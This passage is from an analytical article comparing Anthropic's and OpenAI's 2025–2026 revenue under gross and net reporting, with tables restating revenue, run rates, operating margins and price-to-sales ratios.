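But the Azure method gives exactly $8 billion if Anthropic's cloud sales were $10 billion, or a third of its run rate. A third would have been a reasonable guess for an outsider in April 2026, and it is close to the true figure for 2024, which was 32%. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI worked this way. It is still an easier route to $8 billion than assuming that Amazon and Google kept 57 cents per dollar. (Semafor's estimate of up to $8 billion, published two days before the memo, doesn't corroborate it, because it measured what OpenAI would add by reporting gross.)

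If OpenAI did use this method, it applied its own contract terms to a company with different ones. Under net reporting, a company counts what it receives under its own agreements. OpenAI received 20 cents per dollar from Microsoft, while Anthropic kept about 84 cents per dollar after its partners' cuts in 2025 and about 65 cents in the first half of 2026. Albergotti warned in the Semafor article that the two companies get different percentages from their partnerships, which makes their revenue hard to compare on the same basis.

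The percentages differ partly because Microsoft presumably paid for the computing out of the 80 cents it kept, while Anthropic pays for the computing used for its Bedrock sales.

A fairer version of the Azure comparison would use the amount Anthropic would receive if Amazon paid for the computing and passed on only what was left. In the earlier example of a $100 Bedrock sale with $40 of computing costs, Anthropic would receive $30. If all Anthropic's cloud sales worked that way, its run rate would fall by $9.9 billion.

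That is closer to OpenAI's figure, and it correctly reflects that Anthropic has only about $30 left from such a sale to pay for everything else. But $40 of the $70 subtracted is the cost of running Claude, which net reporting doesn't deduct. OpenAI doesn't deduct computing costs from its own direct sales either.

So neither approach gives $8 billion when applied to Anthropic's actual sales and contracts. The figure is larger than the partners' cuts but smaller than the full effect of OpenAI's Azure method.

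### The estimate of 6% to 10%

In September 2026, a source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower the company's revenue by about 6–10%. On the $30 billion run rate, that would be a reduction of $1.8 billion to $3 billion, less than half of the $8 billion OpenAI claimed. If 47% of sales came through cloud providers, the estimate implies that the providers kept about 13–21 cents of each dollar of those sales.

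The estimate fits 2025 well. Partners' fees that year were about 7.7% of Anthropic's revenue, according to figures that 龙 reports from the prospectus. The estimate is too low for the first half of 2026, when fees were about 17%. That is 7 percentage points above the top of the source's range and 10 points below the 27% that Dresser's claim implies.

The source may have used the 2025 accounts or an old forecast, such as the roughly 10% that The Information projected in February. Anonymous sources close to a company that is about to go public may also prefer a low number, but Axios' article doesn't identify this source or their motive.

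Axios used the estimate to calculate that Anthropic would still be $19 billion to $21 billion ahead of OpenAI under net reporting, given run rates of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. If net reporting cut Anthropic's run rate by 17%, the reduction would be about $11 billion and its lead about $14 billion. Accounting still wouldn't explain the whole gap, as Axios concluded, but it would explain more of it than the source suggested.

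### Which company was ahead in April

Dresser's figures implied that OpenAI was still the larger company. Fortune (2026) put both companies' self-reported revenue at around $2 billion a month, so a fairly small adjustment could have changed which was larger.

Partners would have had to keep about 43 cents of each dollar of cloud sales to bring Anthropic's revenue down from $30 billion to OpenAI's $24 billion. If they had kept 35 cents, Anthropic would have had about $25 billion, slightly more than OpenAI. If they had kept 16 cents, Anthropic would have had nearly $4 billion more than OpenAI.

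The comparison also treated the two companies differently. Dresser wrote that OpenAI reports its Microsoft revenue share net, meaning after paying Microsoft, and Reuters described it the same way. But that is true only of the sales Microsoft made through Azure. The Decoder explains that OpenAI reports its own sales before deducting the 20% it owes Microsoft. The $22 billion figure for Anthropic is therefore revenue after payments to its cloud partners, while the $24 billion figure for OpenAI is revenue before its main payment to Microsoft. Subtracting 20% from OpenAI's $24 billion leaves about $19 billion, less than the $22 billion OpenAI estimated for Anthropic.

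The choice of accounting method could have determined which company had more revenue only for a short time in the spring, when Dresser wrote to staff. In the first quarter, OpenAI led by about $5.7 billion to $4.7 billion, even with Anthropic's sales counted in full. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $11.555 billion, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Reducing Anthropic's figure by 27%, as Dresser's claim would imply, would still leave it at about $8.5 billion.

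### Whether "inflated" is a fair description

Gross reporting makes Anthropic's revenue billions of dollars higher than net reporting would. If "inflated" means only that, Dresser was right, and so was OpenAI in its vaguer claim to investors.

But the word suggests more than that, and Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) treats it as an accusation. Dresser also wrote that OpenAI's approach was closer to the "standards we would be held to as a public company", according to The Decoder. This is the weakest part of her argument, because accounting rules don't favour net revenue for listed companies, and Mills (2026) writes in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that both companies comply with those rules.

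Anthropic still reported gross revenue in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to go public, including in the audited figures for 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a public company would have to report revenue as OpenAI does.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D. A. Davidson, had suggested to Reuters that one reason for Anthropic to list first was to influence how developers of leading AI models report their finances. The first company to go public would set the pattern, and could choose one that favoured its own business. This is a reasonable concern about comparisons between companies, but it doesn't imply that the pattern breaks any rule, and OpenAI had the same reason to list first.

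OpenAI later used the method that Dresser had criticised. In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion. Mills found in October that the run rate was $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method. OpenAI had given investors the higher figure because they wanted one they could compare with Anthropic's. Mills' sources described this as an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue.

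The change raised OpenAI's run rate by 40%. On Dresser's figures, gross reporting had raised Anthropic's by 36%, from $22 billion to $30 billion.

A company can properly give investors a second revenue figure using a rival's accounting method if they know what it is. But the $70 billion figure became public without that explanation, and for several weeks readers couldn't tell that $20 billion of it came from a different way of counting. Anthropic's $30 billion figure had posed a similar problem in April for readers who didn't know that it included the partners' cuts.

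## The two companies' revenue on the same basis

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI had $10.0 billion. These are the latest quarterly results for both companies. Anthropic's figure comes from its amended prospectus. OpenAI's comes from results it shared with investors in November, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Neither figure is audited.

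The table uses the same methods for both companies to restate their revenue for that quarter and two earlier periods. Retained revenue excludes revenue shares and partners' cuts. The last column instead counts the customer's full payment whenever a partner made the sale.

| | As reported | Retained revenue | Every partner sale gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $4.6 billion |
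| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $10.5 billion | about $14.3 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | about $13.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | $12.4 billion | about $9.9 billion | about $13.1 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $14.1 billion | $17.0 billion |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | about $8.0 billion | $10.0–14.0 billion |

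OpenAI was far ahead in 2025 and Anthropic was ahead in both 2026 periods, on every basis. Anthropic's third-quarter lead is $7.0 billion in reported revenue and $6.1 billion in retained revenue. As a percentage, the lead grows from 70% to 76% because OpenAI gives up a larger share of its revenue than Anthropic.

### Assumptions behind the table

OpenAI's retained revenue is estimated here as 80% of its reported revenue. This assumes that Microsoft's 20% share applies to everything OpenAI sells, which neither company has confirmed. If a quarter of OpenAI's revenue were exempt, it would have retained $8.5 billion in the third quarter instead of $8.0 billion. The estimate could also be too high, because it doesn't deduct Amazon's undisclosed cut of OpenAI's sales on Bedrock.

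The Anthropic figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 use the partner fees in its prospectus, which were 7.7% and about 17% of revenue respectively. The third-quarter figure assumes that partners took 17% again. Anthropic would have retained $15.3 billion if they took only 10%, and $13.4 billion if they took 21%, which keeps it well ahead of OpenAI in both cases.

The last column leaves Anthropic's revenue unchanged because Anthropic already counts these sales in full. For OpenAI, it adds the 80% of its Azure sales that Microsoft used to keep. That adds $1.2 billion for 2025, if the $303 million OpenAI received from Microsoft was its share of those sales. It adds about $0.7 billion for the first half of 2026, if the sales grew as fast as Microsoft's AI business and are counted only until 27 April, when Microsoft's payments ended.

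The range for OpenAI's third quarter is wide because it is unclear how much to add to its $10.0 billion of revenue. The low end adds nothing, because OpenAI no longer has any claim on Azure sales. The high end adds 40%, which gives $14.0 billion. That percentage comes from OpenAI's own attempt at a figure comparable with Anthropic's, a September run rate of $70 billion, which Mills traced back to $50 billion under the usual method.

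OpenAI hasn't explained what the extra $20 billion contains. It is about seven times the estimate of Azure sales for the end of March, so either sales through partners grew enormously in six months or the figure includes customer spending that belongs entirely to Microsoft. The second seems more likely. If so, the $14.0 billion measures demand for OpenAI's models and overstates its revenue, though it is still below Anthropic's $17.0 billion.

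### The September 2026 run rates

Axios compared run rates of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, a gap of $25 billion. Its source estimated that net reporting would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6–10%, to between $58.5 billion and $61.1 billion. With OpenAI's revenue unchanged, the gap would be $18.5 billion to $21.1 billion, which rounds to the published range of $19 billion to $21 billion.

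But OpenAI's $40 billion still includes the 20% it owes Microsoft. Subtracting that share leaves OpenAI with $32 billion and widens the gap to between $26.5 billion and $29.1 billion, more than the $25 billion gap between the reported figures.

| Taken off Anthropic's $65 billion | Anthropic's run rate | Gap with OpenAI at $40 billion | Gap with OpenAI at $32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $65.0 billion | $25.0 billion | $33.0 billion |
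| 6% | $61.1 billion | $21.1 billion | $29.1 billion |
| 10% | $58.5 billion | $18.5 billion | $26.5 billion |
| 17% | $54.0 billion | $14.0 billion | $22.0 billion |

An investor who wants to know what Anthropic would report under OpenAI's method needs to adjust only Anthropic's figure, since OpenAI's method leaves Microsoft's share in revenue. Finding out how much money each company keeps requires adjusting both figures. Adjusting only Anthropic's would exclude Amazon's cut from Anthropic's revenue but leave Microsoft's cut in OpenAI's, as if it were an ordinary expense.

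Deducting partners' shares from both companies' revenue widens the reported $25 billion gap if Anthropic's partners take less than 12.3% of its revenue, and narrows it if they take more. That threshold is OpenAI's $8 billion deduction divided by Anthropic's $65 billion in revenue. The anonymous estimate of 6–10% would make the gap in September $27 billion to $29 billion, while the prospectus's 17% for the first half of 2026 would make it about $22 billion. The prospectus is better evidence, so the gap was probably nearer $22 billion.

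These figures also depend on the 20% rate applying to all of OpenAI's revenue. If the average rate were actually 15%, OpenAI would keep $34 billion and each gap in the last column would be $2 billion smaller. The cap on OpenAI's payments doesn't affect these figures, because OpenAI won't reach it for years.

The dates of the figures affect the comparison about as much as the accounting does. Sacra dates Anthropic's $65 billion to July. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at the end of September at roughly $50 billion, not $40 billion. That $10 billion difference is larger than the $8 billion adjustment for Microsoft's share.

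By late autumn the gap had grown again. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The reported gap is about $30 billion. After deducting 17% from Anthropic's figure and 20% from OpenAI's, it is about $26 billion.

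### Computing costs and operating results

Both companies spend far more on computing than on revenue sharing. The next table gives each company's 2026 results by quarter. The adjusted margins leave out the cost of paying staff in shares, and Anthropic's also leave out non-cash charitable contributions.

| 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Its computing costs | Its operating result | Its adjusted operating margin | OpenAI's revenue | Its adjusted operating margin |
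|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion (72% of revenue) | –$1.7 billion | about –12% | $5.7 billion | not public |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | about $5.5 billion (48%) | +$1.0 billion | 19% | $6.7 billion | –150% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion (58%) | –$0.6 billion | 15% | $10.0 billion | –109% |

Anthropic's costs and margin for the first quarter of 2026 are calculated by subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year totals that Rijo and Sacra give. In the first quarter of 2025, computing cost Anthropic 251% of its revenue. The fall in that share to 48% produced the company's only quarterly operating profit of 2026 so far.

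Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter, although its revenue rose by another 47%. Rijo reports that the company attributed this mainly to two expenses. It spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

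Anthropic spent about 21 times as much on computing as on partner fees in 2025. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, puts computing and infrastructure at $7.33 billion that year and partner fees at $351 million. In the first half of 2026, the fees rose to $2.7–2.8 billion, nearly a third of the $8.9 billion computing bill. Revenue sharing has become a serious cost for Anthropic, but a change of a few percent in its computing costs would still matter more than the same percentage change in partner fees.

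OpenAI hasn't published its total computing costs. Of the $17.2 billion in costs it owed Microsoft for 2025, about $2.6 billion was probably the revenue share. Most of the other $14.6 billion was presumably computing, which alone would exceed OpenAI's revenue for the year. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10.0 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its costs were $20.9 billion, excluding stock compensation. Microsoft's 20% share of revenue would account for $2.0 billion of those costs. Without it, OpenAI would still have had an adjusted operating loss of $8.9 billion.

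The adjusted loss is also incomplete because it leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Adding that pay brings the loss to $13.5 billion, the same operating loss that Landymore reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). OpenAI therefore lost $1.35 for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost about 3 cents.

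A year earlier Anthropic had the worse ratio, with a 2025 operating loss of $8.06 billion, or $1.76 per dollar of revenue, compared with $1.60 at OpenAI. Retained revenue would not have shown this difference or its later reversal. OpenAI's retained revenue and operating loss in 2025 were both about two and a half times Anthropic's.

Retained revenue also doesn't subtract what a company spends on finding customers itself. When Amazon brings in a customer for Claude, its fee is subtracted from Anthropic's retained revenue, but OpenAI's retained revenue stays the same if it hires salespeople or buys advertising to win that customer. OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, equal to 44% of its revenue. It pays Microsoft's 20% on top of that, whereas a partner's fee replaces some of what Anthropic would otherwise spend on selling.

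Some retained revenue is also less secure than the rest. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms, according to Sacra. That is $1.7–2.3 billion, which Anthropic could lose by enforcing its rules. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that some outside experts think much of this revenue came from people querying Claude on a huge scale to train other models.

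### Profit, margins and valuation

Operating profit and cash flow are the safest measures for comparing the companies, because switching between gross and net reporting changes neither. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026 despite an operating loss of $1.3 billion, partly because share-based pay and the donation charges use no cash. Forlini, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. Cash burn usually also includes spending on equipment, so the two figures aren't exactly equivalent, but the gap is too large for differing definitions to explain.

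Using retained revenue instead of reported revenue makes both profits and losses larger as a percentage of revenue, because the same dollar amount is divided by a smaller number. Anthropic's second-quarter profit of $974 million is 8.4% of its reported revenue, or about 10% of its retained revenue if partners took 17%. OpenAI's adjusted loss for the third quarter is 109% of its reported revenue and 136% of its retained revenue.

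The distortion is greater for gross margins, because OpenAI's margin probably already deducts Microsoft's share, while Anthropic's leaves out its partners' cuts. In 2025 the two margins looked similar, at 43% for OpenAI and, by SemiAnalysis' estimate, 38% for Anthropic. When both are calculated on the revenue left after partners' cuts, OpenAI's rises to 53% and Anthropic's falls to about 33%.

(More recent gross margins are harder to pin down. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $2.4 billion as Anthropic's cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, which implies a margin of about 85%. But the same article puts computing for research at $9.7 billion, more than the $8.9 billion Sacra's figures imply for all of Anthropic's computing in those months. At least one of these numbers must cover something different.)

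Growth rates also change slightly. Anthropic's reported revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. Its retained revenue grew less, to about 12 or 13 times the year-earlier figure, because its partners were taking a larger share of each sale.

Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue depends heavily on whether the adjustment covers both. In the third quarter, its share was 63% on reported revenue and 64% on retained revenue. If only Anthropic's figure is net, its share falls to 58%. If OpenAI's revenue is grossed up to $14.0 billion and Anthropic's is $17.0 billion, Anthropic's share is 55%.

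The same is true of price-to-sales ratios, which divide a company's value by its annual revenue. Anthropic listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and in early December its shares traded 45% above the offer price, valuing the company at about $2.2 trillion. OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *钱”途未卜？* (卓 and 陈, 2026). The table shows those values divided by four times third-quarter revenue.

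| | Value | Price to reported revenue | Price to retained revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.2 trillion | 32 | 39 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 31 | 39 |

If both companies' revenue is measured on the same basis, whichever basis is used, investors were paying almost the same price per dollar of revenue at each, or would have been if OpenAI had obtained its valuation. Correcting only Anthropic's revenue would give a price of $39 per dollar of revenue for Anthropic and $31 for OpenAI, making Anthropic's shares look about a quarter more expensive.

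Careful investors would accept a higher multiple when valuing Anthropic on its retained revenue, because that revenue is lower but comes with a higher operating margin. If they kept the multiple at 32, Anthropic's value would fall by about $370 billion, with no change in its profit or cash.

They may also rely on other evidence. Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures, whom Fried quotes, based the case for a very high valuation on Anthropic's fast growth, high margin and operating profit. He based the case against it on the company's $637 billion of computing commitments and its customers' freedom to leave. Switching to net reporting would slightly change the growth rate and the margin, but not the profit or the commitments.
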